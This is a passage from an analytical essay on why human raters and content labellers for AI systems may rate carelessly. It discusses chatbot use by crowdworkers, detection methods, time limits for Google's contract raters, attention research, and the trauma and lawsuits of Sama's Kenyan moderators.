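The best-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers is now old. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish human summaries from ChatGPT's and applied it to the 46 summaries they received. It flagged 46% as AI-generated with a lenient threshold and 33% with a strict one.

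The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. Still, 46 summaries is a small sample, and the researchers chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They paid a dollar for about four minutes' work, or $15 an hour. A worwho pasted in a chatbot's summary after one minute would have earned $60 an hour.

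Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that apparent AI use varied widely by platform. In July and August 2025, they surveyed a total of 250 people about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and counted anyone who seemed to have written at least one open-ended answer with AI. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific, another marketplace for paid online studies, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which answers were AI-generated.

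The most recent evidence comes from the people who commission such work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These are shares of researchers who noticed AI use, so they don't directly measure the share of workers who used it.

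The 44 researchers relied on much the same clues as OpenAI's checkers. Nearly two-thirds mentioned an AI-like style, and as many mentioned suspiciously fast work. More than half removed the suspect answers from their data, but 14% kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of this survey.

All of these figures concern written answers. Project Lily's raters write summaries and critiques, so they can paste in AI text, and checkers can examine the style of what they submit. Checkers have no writing to examine when a rater only clicks on A or B.

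### Gold questions catch the wrong cheats

Gold questions, whose answers the company already knows, work well against random clicking. Suppose a company hides ten of them in a batch and requires eight right answers. A rater who picks randomly between two options passes about 5% of the time. If the questions are clear enough for careful raters to get 95% right, a careful rater passes 99% of the time.

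Harder gold questions would test judgement better, but more honest raters would fail. If careful raters get only 80% right, about a third will fail the same test. A company can reduce this by using many more questions, but it then pays for more answers it already has. So the questions tend to be easy, and the company learns least about how raters handle difficult comparisons, where their judgement is especially valuable.

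Many researchers use cruder methods. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of how people label posts about well-being, included three attention checks in every bundle of 30 posts. Each check told the participant which label to select, and the researchers excluded the labels of anyone who failed two of the three. They also banned the use of AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who selected and copied text.

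An attention check shows that a person or a model read the instruction. Xu and Malkin note that language models pass such checks at least as well as people do. Models also do at least as well on easy gold questions, so a rater who pastes everything into a chatbot may look more diligent than a tired one who reads every word. Gold questions also miss a saboteur who can recognise them, since that person will answer them correctly.

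### Scoring what a rater adds to a chatbot's answer

Zhang and colleagues developed a method for catching AI use when nobody knows the right answers and there is no prose to examine. It is a form of peer prediction, which scores people by how their answers relate to their colleagues' answers. Two raters who use the same chatbot will agree closely, so the method gives credit only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't account for.

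For a choice between two answers, it works like this:

1. The company has a chatbot answer the same questions as the raters.
2. It sorts the questions into groups by the chatbot's answer, so that one group holds all the questions on which the chatbot chose B.
3. Within a group, it takes a question the rater answered and finds a colleague who answered it too. The rater gains a point if the two agree.
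4. It then takes a different question from the same group and looks up the colleague's answer. The rater loses a point if their answer to the first question matches the colleague's answer to this one.
5. It repeats this many times, and averages the results with larger groups counting for more.

Step 4 defeats copying. Suppose the chatbot chose B in 100 comparisons, and B is better in 75 of them and A in 25. Careful raters, who are right 80% of the time, will choose A in 35% of these comparisons. The table shows how four kinds of rater would do when paired with a careful colleague.

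| Rater | Agrees on the same question | Agrees across different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 68% | 54.5% | 0.135 |
| Copies the chatbot | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the worse answer | 32% | 45.5% | −0.135 |

If the company looked only at agreement, it could barely tell the copier from the careful rater. But the copier always says B in this group, so they match the colleague just as often when the two are answering different questions. The careful rater's agreement depends on what is in the answers, so it drops when the questions differ.

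The saboteur's score is as far below zero as the careful rater's is above it. Someone who reliably picks the worse answer has to read both. A company that noticed the pattern could reverse that person's ratings and use them, but it couldn't recover anything useful from random clicks.

For scales with more than two points, the method first uses the data to find which pairs of answers occur together more often than they would by chance, and counts those pairs as agreement.

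Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some raters in real datasets with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied a language model, some answered at random, and others gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The researchers measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen genuine rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

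The new method averaged 0.85 on comparisons of chatbot answers when the cheats used GPT-4, compared with 0.70 for the best older method. It led by only 0.01 to 0.02 on hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. Older methods often did better when nobody used AI and all the cheats gave random or biased answers.

An AUC of 0.85 is useful for estimating how much of a dataset is spoiled, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing a rater, because in 15% of pairs of one cheat and one genuine rater, the cheat would score higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some low-scoring raters may have had difficult items, while others may have been real cheats in the original data.

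The method also works best when the company's chatbot resembles the one the cheats use. When the two models differed, the cheats' answers often stayed related to other people's answers in ways the company's model couldn't account for. A rater who first forms an opinion and then blends it with a chatbot's could also escape detection. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. If newer models predict human preferences better, honest raters will have less opportunity to earn points.

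When raters disagree with their colleagues because they know more, the method can't distinguish their disagreement from noise. For example, a pharmacist might be the only rater to notice a dangerous drug interaction.

### Does anonymity lower people's standards?

Psychologists once expected anonymous people in groups to lose their self-restraint, an idea known as deindividuation. *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters* (Diener, Fraser and colleagues, 1976) supported this idea. In the study, a woman told more than 1,300 children to take one sweet each and then left the room. Of the children who had come alone and given their names, 7.5% stole, compared with 21% of anonymous children who were alone and 57% of anonymous children in groups.

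Later studies suggested that anonymity doesn't always make people behave worse. In *Deindividuation and Valence of Cues* (1979), Johnson and Downing dressed women in either robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan or nurses' uniforms, and let them choose the strength of an electric shock. The women in nurses' uniforms chose milder shocks when nobody could identify them. In *Deindividuation and Antinormative Behavior* (1998), Postmes and Spears pooled 60 studies and found little support for the idea that anonymity makes people break norms in general. It seems to make them follow whatever norm the immediate group suggests. The Halloween figures fit this, since a child in a group can watch the others help themselves.

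On this view, raters are influenced mainly by what they think their colleagues do. A newcomer to a Slack channel full of suspected AI answers may conclude that everyone cheats, or that anyone who cheats loses their job. Either belief could spread quickly among people who never meet.

Raters are also less anonymous than they appear, because their employers know who they are even if users and the public don't. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", a woman using the name Katya describes joining Mercor. The company required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her whose AI she was training, and managers referred only to "the client".

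None of these psychologists studied raters, and Ariely's experiment with unnamed students changed recognition along with anonymity.

### Pay, insecurity and boredom

Low pay gives people a reason to hurry, but it can't explain all AI use. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the basic five-minute survey on both platforms, and AI use was still many times higher on Mechanical Turk. The two platforms attract different workers, have different rules and may have different norms. Some AI training work also pays well. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialists.

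The way companies pay raters may matter as much as the amount. A rater paid a fixed fee per task earns more by having a chatbot do the work. A rater paid by the hour only gets more rest, unless the company also limits the time for each answer, as in the dispute over Google's raters.

Raters' job insecurity is easier to document than its effect on how carefully they work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates among the people who do this work. Katya had lost her career in content marketing to AI, and Mercor was inviting her to train the model to do "the worst version of it imaginable", in the English wording of Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*.

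She had as good a reason as anyone to sabotage the work, but she liked it. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project, she joined an induction call at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing. The job was to rate chatbots' conversations with real users, and she worked until she had to sleep.

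Job insecurity made Katya work harder and longer than a rater with a guaranteed week's work would have needed to, and fatigue may well have made her ratings worse by the end of the night. She showed no sign of having stopped caring about users.

The dismissed contractor described something closer to boredom. They said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt "no joy in the work" and no sense of contributing to society. Bandura might call "a little boost" euphemistic labelling, though most people would choose gentle words to explain the decision to use AI after losing the job over it. The complaint about joy and purpose may also be true.

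Xu and Malkin's longer survey is a weak test of boredom because it took only ten minutes, far less than a week of rating. Doubling the length to ten minutes had comparatively little effect on AI use among Prolific participants. Telling raters more about the purpose of their work might help with boredom, though for Chandler and Kapelner's workers it raised output more clearly than accuracy. A rater who believes their vote is worthless because there are hundreds of other raters is more like the workers who expected their labels to be thrown away. The company could correct that belief by telling raters how many people rate each item.

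## Google's raters and the time allowed for each answer

Many of the people who rate Google's AI answers work for outsourcing firms such as Telus and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, or for the staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic with workers. Their most consistent complaint is that they don't get enough time to judge an answer properly.

The rater who told 404 Media about choosing answers at random had stopped trying, but Google's raters mostly say they want to do the job well and can't. If they are right, a heavy workload can lower the quality of ratings even when no rater has morally disengaged.

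### Minutes per task

The complaint goes back to Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. In 2023 Bloomberg interviewed people who reviewed Bard's answers for the contractors Appen and Accenture. Some had as little as three minutes to check an answer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises their account, including pay as low as $14 an hour.

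In September 2025 The Guardian published *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, based on interviews with GlobalLogic's raters. One said that her limit had dropped within months from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Another had ten minutes. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published the same month by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a fact-checker on Google projects described having five minutes for each task. Limits differ between projects, so these figures don't prove that Google's contractors have cut time limits everywhere.

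At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a rater needs just over four minutes to read two 500-word answers. A five-minute limit therefore leaves less than a minute to check whether either answer is true.

Raters who take longer may lose money. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Someone who spent ten minutes would be paid for five. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer*, an undated job advertisement for work on an unnamed search engine, estimates earnings at $14 an hour but bases pay on tasks completed. At that rate, a five-minute task would pay about $1.17, and a rater who took ten minutes to do it properly would earn $7 an hour.

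A shorter limit lowers the number of errors caught even if the rater tries just as hard. Suppose that a rater finds 90% of false statements in 15 minutes, and that each minute of checking has the same chance of revealing a falsehood the rater hasn't yet found. The share found in $t$ minutes is then

$$1 - 0.1^{t/15}$$

The same rater would find 78% of the errors in ten minutes and 54% in five. A company that looked only at errors caught would conclude that the rater had become much less careful, although the rater's effort per minute had not changed.

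Timers also affect people quickly. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing AI training work for an unnamed employer after a government career in which managers would delay a launch for weeks to fix a bug. The new employer's software timed each task and reassigned it if Salomons took too long. Salomons recognised within a few hours that the limits rewarded speed over accuracy. The gradual moral disengagement that Bandura described could hardly have set in by then, though the account isn't evidence about Google.

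### What the union's survey can show

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) is a branch of the Communications Workers of America that organises Google's contractors. It published the report with TechEquity as part of a campaign for better conditions (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They first tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks.

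People with grievances are more likely to answer such a survey, so its percentages may not hold for raters in general. Its respondents also worked for 28 contractors, many with no connection to Google. The report contains no replies from the companies.

Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those, or at least a third of the whole sample, said this time was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey did not measure accuracy, so it can't show how many more errors these workers made.

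One of AWU-CWA and TechEquity's headline figures is that 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but this includes everyone who did not answer "never". About 46% said it happened at least several times a week, and another 37% said at least once a month, which an employer might reasonably regard as occasional.

More than 60% of respondents had escalated or skipped tasks because the time limit was too short, and 33% did so every week. This is some evidence that the timer has not made most workers indifferent, since a worker who no longer cared could submit a guess instead of leaving the task for somebody who may have time to do it properly. But skipping can also protect a worker's own scores, so workers may not be doing it out of concern for users.

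### Questions that raters can't judge

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's guidelines required raters to skip a prompt if they lacked essential expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, describes the rule that replaced this one. Raters had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could skip a prompt only if it was missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

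Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that the change need not affect Gemini's accuracy because raters would judge only what they understood. That is reasonable if the company keeps scores for layout and truth separate and reads the raters' notes. Otherwise, a rater who did not know whether a drug dose was safe could give a good rating to a well-presented answer about it.

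One rater told The Guardian about having to enter details on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about. She imagined somebody sitting in a car after the diagnosis, searching for the information she was editing. Picturing a possible victim in much more detail than the job required distressed her, but it didn't give her the knowledge of oncology she lacked.

A rater can also be confident without having the expertise to judge an answer. One rater, who worked for a GlobalLogic subcontractor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by certain medicines, and called this "completely false". However, the American Academy of Neurology concluded in its 2013 guideline that ginkgo extract probably helps and that doctors should consider it. The model may have overstated the benefit by suggesting that ginkgo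 could control the condition, but the rater seems to have been wrong too. Nothing suggests that the rater was careless, since they noticed the claim and remembered it.

Raters also approve some content because the rules allow it. One rater told The Guardian that since early 2025, Google's model had been allowed to repeat a racial slur if the user had typed it first. Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed. A rater who passes such an answer without objection may be displacing responsibility onto the rule, or may agree that quoting a user's word is different from insulting someone.

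### Scores that teach raters little

Only 14% of the union's respondents thought their employer had made the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to be 97% accurate but received hardly any training, and that the written guidance didn't cover many of the answers they saw. Another worker pointed out that people can't improve if nobody explains why a task was rejected.

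Unclear scores make speed more important, because raters can see the timer but not their own accuracy. One contractor called the time target "the almighty driver", especially when colleagues were losing their jobs. Another described a meeting in which the head of Google's rating projects told workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because they had not yet won the project.

Raters may also think it risky to complain. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of Google's "super-raters" at GlobalLogic, alleged in a complaint that the company had restricted what workers could discuss on its internal channels after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions (Fortune, 2025). Workers who expect trouble for discussing pay may also hesitate to report that a time limit is too short.

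Google distances itself from these conditions. When Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI, Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. NPR reported in 2023 that Google's standards on healthcare and sick leave applied only to contractors who worked for it at least 30 hours a week, while Appen's raters could work no more than 29.

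Google also told Engadget that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. A rater could easily take this to mean that individual ratings don't matter. But a company that uses poor ratings to measure its systems may release a faulty system.

### Attention falls over a long watch

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on long periods of monitoring to find out why radar operators missed signals. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key whenever they saw this happen.

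They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Most of the fall came by the second half-hour, which suggests that raters can start missing things before they are exhausted.

Performance held up when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and also when the experimenter told them whether they had caught or missed each signal. Google's raters say they often lack this kind of feedback, so unclear scores may harm their attention as well as their morale.

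Someone rating text has to act on every item, unlike someone watching a dial for a signal, and this variety may help raters stay attentive. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2017), Hata, Krishna and colleagues analysed nine million image annotations by Mechanical Turk workers, some of whom had repeated the same task for weeks or months. The quality of each worker's annotations was very stable throughout.

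The result also makes fatigue a less likely explanation for the fall in accuracy among Chandler and Kapelner's most prolific workers. But those who carried on for months on Mechanical Turk had chosen to, and people who tired easily had probably left. The workers also had no five-minute limit like the one Google's raters describe. And a rater's accuracy can stay the same from month to month but still fall over the course of each evening.

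### Rare faults are easier to miss

A chatbot that seldom makes dangerous mistakes is harder to check than one that makes them often. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the general principle in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using a task modelled on airport baggage screening in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

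This is the low-prevalence effect, in which people who rarely find faults become quicker to decide that nothing is there, even though the faults are no harder to see. Suppose 10,000 chatbot answers include 100 that are dangerous. A checker would overlook 7 of them at the first miss rate and 30 at the last.

Professionals with strong reasons to care make the same mistake. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added mammograms to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and later showed the same images to radiologists in a laboratory session where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They did worse in the clinic even though most of the images there belonged to women waiting for a result, which suggests that a sense of responsibility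 towards patients is not enough to prevent such misses.

Part of the effect may come from people pressing the wrong key in haste. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could correct their previous response, although Wolfe and colleagues later found it in tasks where correction helped little. A button for returning to the last answer would be a simple improvement for raters if the timer allowed enough time to use it.

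The closest test on written material is *Hacking the Human* (2018), in which Sawyer and Hancock had people sort emails, some of which carried a cyberattack. People detected a smaller share of the attacks when attacks made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 20%. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on chatbot answers.

Rarity can also make people stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to decide which research proposals were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous ones they would earlier have accepted. Later work by Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggests that the effect of rarity depends partly on feedback. People who learn after each decision whether they were right tend to miss rare targets, while people who get no feedback tend to count more things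 as targets.

Raters might therefore overlook a rare wrong dose but become harsher about slightly rude answers. According to the research, feedback is also less straightforward than Mackworth's results imply, because it can keep people alert and still teach them that faults are rare.

### Stopping when an answer seems good enough

Satisficing is the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing rater might read answer A, find nothing obviously wrong, and choose it after only glancing at answer B.

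Caplin, Dean and Martin observed people doing this in *Search and Satisficing* (2011). They offered participants lists of sums, such as "seven minus three plus two", and paid them the value of the sum they chose. Participants failed to choose the most valuable sum 7% of the time when the list had ten short sums, and 65% of the time when it had forty long ones. In a second version, the researchers tracked which sum each person favoured as time passed. Most people seemed to work through the list and stop when they reached a sum they considered high enough.

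Only the participants' own money was at stake, so indifference to others can't explain their failures. Working out forty sums takes effort, and finding a slightly better one may not be worth it. A rater with five minutes has a similar reason to stop early. Some raters save time by asking a chatbot, and one GlobalLogic rater said managers had told the team to do this with Gemini.

The survey researcher Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that people satisfice more, settling for a good-enough answer, when a question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it and when they are less motivated. The rule against skipping unfamiliar prompts could create the first two conditions. Moral disengagement could explain only the third, and low pay or boredom can reduce motivation just as easily.

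Hata and colleagues directly tested whether workers satisfice, or do only as much as they have to, by varying how good an annotation had to be to be accepted. A lower threshold did not produce worse work. Workers who were already good enough carried on as before, and those who weren't tended to leave. So it would be wrong to assume that raters will always do the minimum. But the experiment changed the standard rather than the time allowed, and a conscientious person can more easily exceed a low standard than ignore a time limit.

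### Does concern shrink as the numbers grow?

Vigilance, rarity and satisficing affect how well people look. Research on compassion fade concerns their feelings instead, and has found that people can feel less concern for each victim, and sometimes give less in total, as the number of victims grows.

In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) studied how people respond to a single identified person. They paid people five dollars for an unrelated survey and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. On average, people who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

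This research has not replicated well. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley estimated the advantage of an identified victim at a correlation of only 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues also failed to reproduce a well-known experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which people were more generous towards one identified child than towards a group. However, a 2019 meta-analysis of compassion fade by Butts, Lunt and colleagues found that people were somewhat less willing to help as the number of victims rose. The effect may exist, but it is probably small and depends on the circumstances.

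In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) offered an explanation close to moral disengagement. They found that people felt less compassion for eight children than for one only when they expected to be asked for money. People seemed to hold back their feelings because caring about so many would be costly. By analogy, a rater judging two hundred medical answers in a shift might avoid thinking about patients because there isn't time to act on any concern for them.

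No study seems to have tested compassion fade on raters, and the analogy with donors is loose. A donor knows that the victims exist, while a rater sees an answer that might mislead somebody later. The rater who worried about chemotherapy had reviewed large numbers of answers and still felt a great deal when picturing one patient. Compassion fade also can't occur in a rater who never pictures anyone, because that rater feels no compassion to begin with.

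### Blaming the timer

Most of the loss of care that Google's raters describe can be explained without moral disengagement. A five-minute limit alone could make raters miss many errors, and the rule against skipping unfamiliar prompts could make them miss more. Raters who miss rare faults late in a shift would be behaving much like Mackworth's watchers and the radiologists, and there is no reason to doubt that those groups were conscientious.

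A moral explanation is needed when a rater notices a danger and could do something about it. Suppose two raters have five minutes to compare the answers about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. The first is still looking up the interaction when the time runs out, and submits a guess. Only the second displaces responsibility. That rater realises after three minutes that the reassuring answer could hurt someone and has a working button to escalate it, but approves it anyway because "they set the timer".

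Real cases often fall between these two. A rater who escalates may lose pay or a place on the project, and a rater who earns $14 an hour is not making an excuse by taking that risk seriously. The people who set the time limit also have more power than the rater to prevent the resulting errors.

People above the raters could also displace responsibility. Google points to GlobalLogic as the employer, and the contractors' managers can point to the client they must satisfy. Both may be right about the contract, but neither has to take responsibility for a dangerous answer that a rater passed in a hurry. The union's survey didn't include the people who set the time limits, though Bandura's theory may fit them better than it fits the raters.

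A company could test fairly cheaply whether raters miss faults because they lack time or because they don't care. It could give a random half of its raters twice as long for the same tasks, at full pay for the extra minutes, and hide serious faults among the answers. Raters who had only lacked time should use the extra minutes and catch more faults. If they submitted just as quickly as before, lack of time would be a poor excuse for the faults they missed, though habit, boredom or ignorance could still explain them. The company would then need to ask the raters which faults they had noticed and why they let them pass.

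## Moderators and labellers of violent content

Google's raters want more time to read each answer, but reading violent content carefully harms the people who label or moderate it. They may protect themselves by feeling less, and if this worsens their judgment, it affects everyone who relies on their decisions.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending text to Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME magazine, describes the project based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

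Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers labelled the passages, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labelled examples to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to catch such text before users saw it. The labels also helped remove similar text from the training data of later models. A careless label could therefore expose people the worker would never hear of to harmful text.

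Three of the workers said they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 a shift, a worker who took no breaks would have had just over two minutes for each passage, about half the time it takes to read 1,000 words. Sama said the workers labelled 70 passages per shift, which would allow nearly eight minutes each. If Sama is right, these workers had more time per item than many of Google's raters.

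Junior labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, depending on whether they met targets that included accuracy and speed. They earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Sama said pay ranged from $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also covered its infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders.

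All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read about, and said of the work, "That was torture." They said the counselling was unhelpful and rare, because managers wanted them to be more productive. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, much as Google pointed to GlobalLogic. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

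Perrigo's account contains no accuracy figures, but it includes one small sign of care. A labeller couldn't tell whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence, because its treatment of consent was ambiguous, and she asked OpenAI's researchers how to label it rather than guessing. The document records no answer. The workers earned commission for accuracy, though, which may explain why she asked, and one question is weak evidence about three dozen people.

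Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said that OpenAI had asked for images in some illegal categories for a separate pilot project, and that its East Africa team had raised concerns. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted illegal material. Workers said their managers told them the reason was TIME's recent article about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

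Some of the labellers lost their jobs, and most of the others moved to work without the bonus. When managers explained that they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, the workers replied that this work was how they provided for their families. So a person who keeps reading this material for months may do so because they need the money, even if it troubles them.

### The Facebook moderators' lawsuits

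Daniel Motaung, a South African who had reviewed Facebook posts for Sama, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued over losing their jobs when Meta closed the Nairobi operation. According to Nothias's 2026 overview of the litigation, Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead.

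The case has moved slowly since then. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported that the labour court had postponed rulings due in February 2026. In April the court ordered a Meta director and several of Sama's witnesses to appear for cross-examination, and refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reported that the court had combined the petitions and that the moderators were waiting for a hearing date.

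Sama laid off more than 1,100 Kenyan workers that month after its contract with Meta ended. In August, 30 former workers brought a new suit (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Some of their claims concern AI training, since they say they had to label sexual and violent footage, including video from Meta's smart glasses. The dispute was still going on in mid-November, when the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

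The companies deny the moderators' claims and say that professionals at the workplace looked after their mental health. The claims are therefore still allegations, though much of the moderators' account is in sworn evidence. One said that nobody had warned him about the content and that on his first day he watched militants torture and kill five men. He carried on because he did not want to lose a job he had just started.

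Odongo (2026) reports from the court records in *The human cost of keeping social media clean* that moderators at first had 70 seconds for each item and later 50. In that time they had to read or watch the item, find any violation, decide what to do and apply labels. One moderator, under the pseudonym Yaro, described becoming "just a machine doing tasks every 50 seconds".

Yaro's complaint of feeling like a machine doesn't fit Bandura's concept of dehumanisation, which describes how people see those they harm, not how they see themselves. Someone who feels like a machine might also come to see a dying man as an item in a queue, but showing that would take other evidence, and the complaint suggests that Yaro minded.

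### What the measurements of distress cover

In the Kenyan case, Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. Odongo reports that 81% of those evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, with symptoms that had lasted at least a year after they left the job. At least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication.

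These diagnoses are good evidence that many of the people suing are ill. They can't show how common such illness is among moderators, because the people who have suffered most have the most reason to join a lawsuit. The diagnoses also come without a comparison group of other young people in Nairobi who lost insecure jobs at the same time.

Moderators surveyed outside the courts report less severe but still considerable distress. Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024). More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a quarter had low wellbeing. Those who saw distressing content more often reported more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning PTSD-like symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. Supportive colleagues and feedback about the importance of the job seemed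 to weaken this effect.

The rise in distress with exposure makes it more plausible that the content itself does some of the harm. But moderators reported their exposure and distress at the same time, and distressed people may remember seeing more. The survey also missed people who had already quit, so it may understate the harm.

For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems for harmful outputs, and interviewed 22, both in the summer of 2023. They later held workshops with 14. Workers described inadequate tools, poorly chosen performance metrics, poor support and few chances of promotion, all of which can discourage people for reasons unrelated to conscience. More than three-quarters of those surveyed were full-time employees, so their conditions may have been much better than those of the outsourced workers in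 Nairobi.

Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the harm. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2024) started with 1,673 papers and reviewed 143 that test whether psychological questionnaires work in related occupations, such as social work, nursing and emergency response, rather than among moderators. They picked out 12 questionnaires that researchers could adapt, but found serious gaps in testing in the regions where content review is common.

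Those gaps can distort results. A question about how a nurse treats her patients makes little sense for a moderator, who never meets the people in the videos. A cut-off for "severe" distress that works among American social workers may flag too many or too few people in Kenya. The questionnaires also differ in purpose. Some help clinicians diagnose individuals, while others, such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory, came out of research on stress in organisations.

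Burnout is an awkward measure of moral disengagement because it combines emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. If burnt-out moderators made more mistakes, researchers would still have to work out whether exhaustion or cynicism was responsible. Mistakes caused by exhaustion would need no moral explanation. Even cynical moderators might be cynical only about their employer and still care about the people in the videos.

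Numbness is the least well measured of these complaints. Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024), in *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, describe emotional numbing among people who label hate speech, but they drew on existing literature and interviewed nobody because they lacked ethical approval. A counselling psychologist told Odongo that when people suppress their emotions day after day, "the brain eventually forgets how to feel at all". The psychologist was explaining what moderators report, and gave no measurement of how many feel this way.

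Moderators report numbness that continues at home, so that they lose interest in sex or can no longer connect with their children. This suggests one difference from moral disengagement, since dehumanisation in Bandura's sense is selective and does not reduce a person's affection for people other than its targets.

### Moral injury

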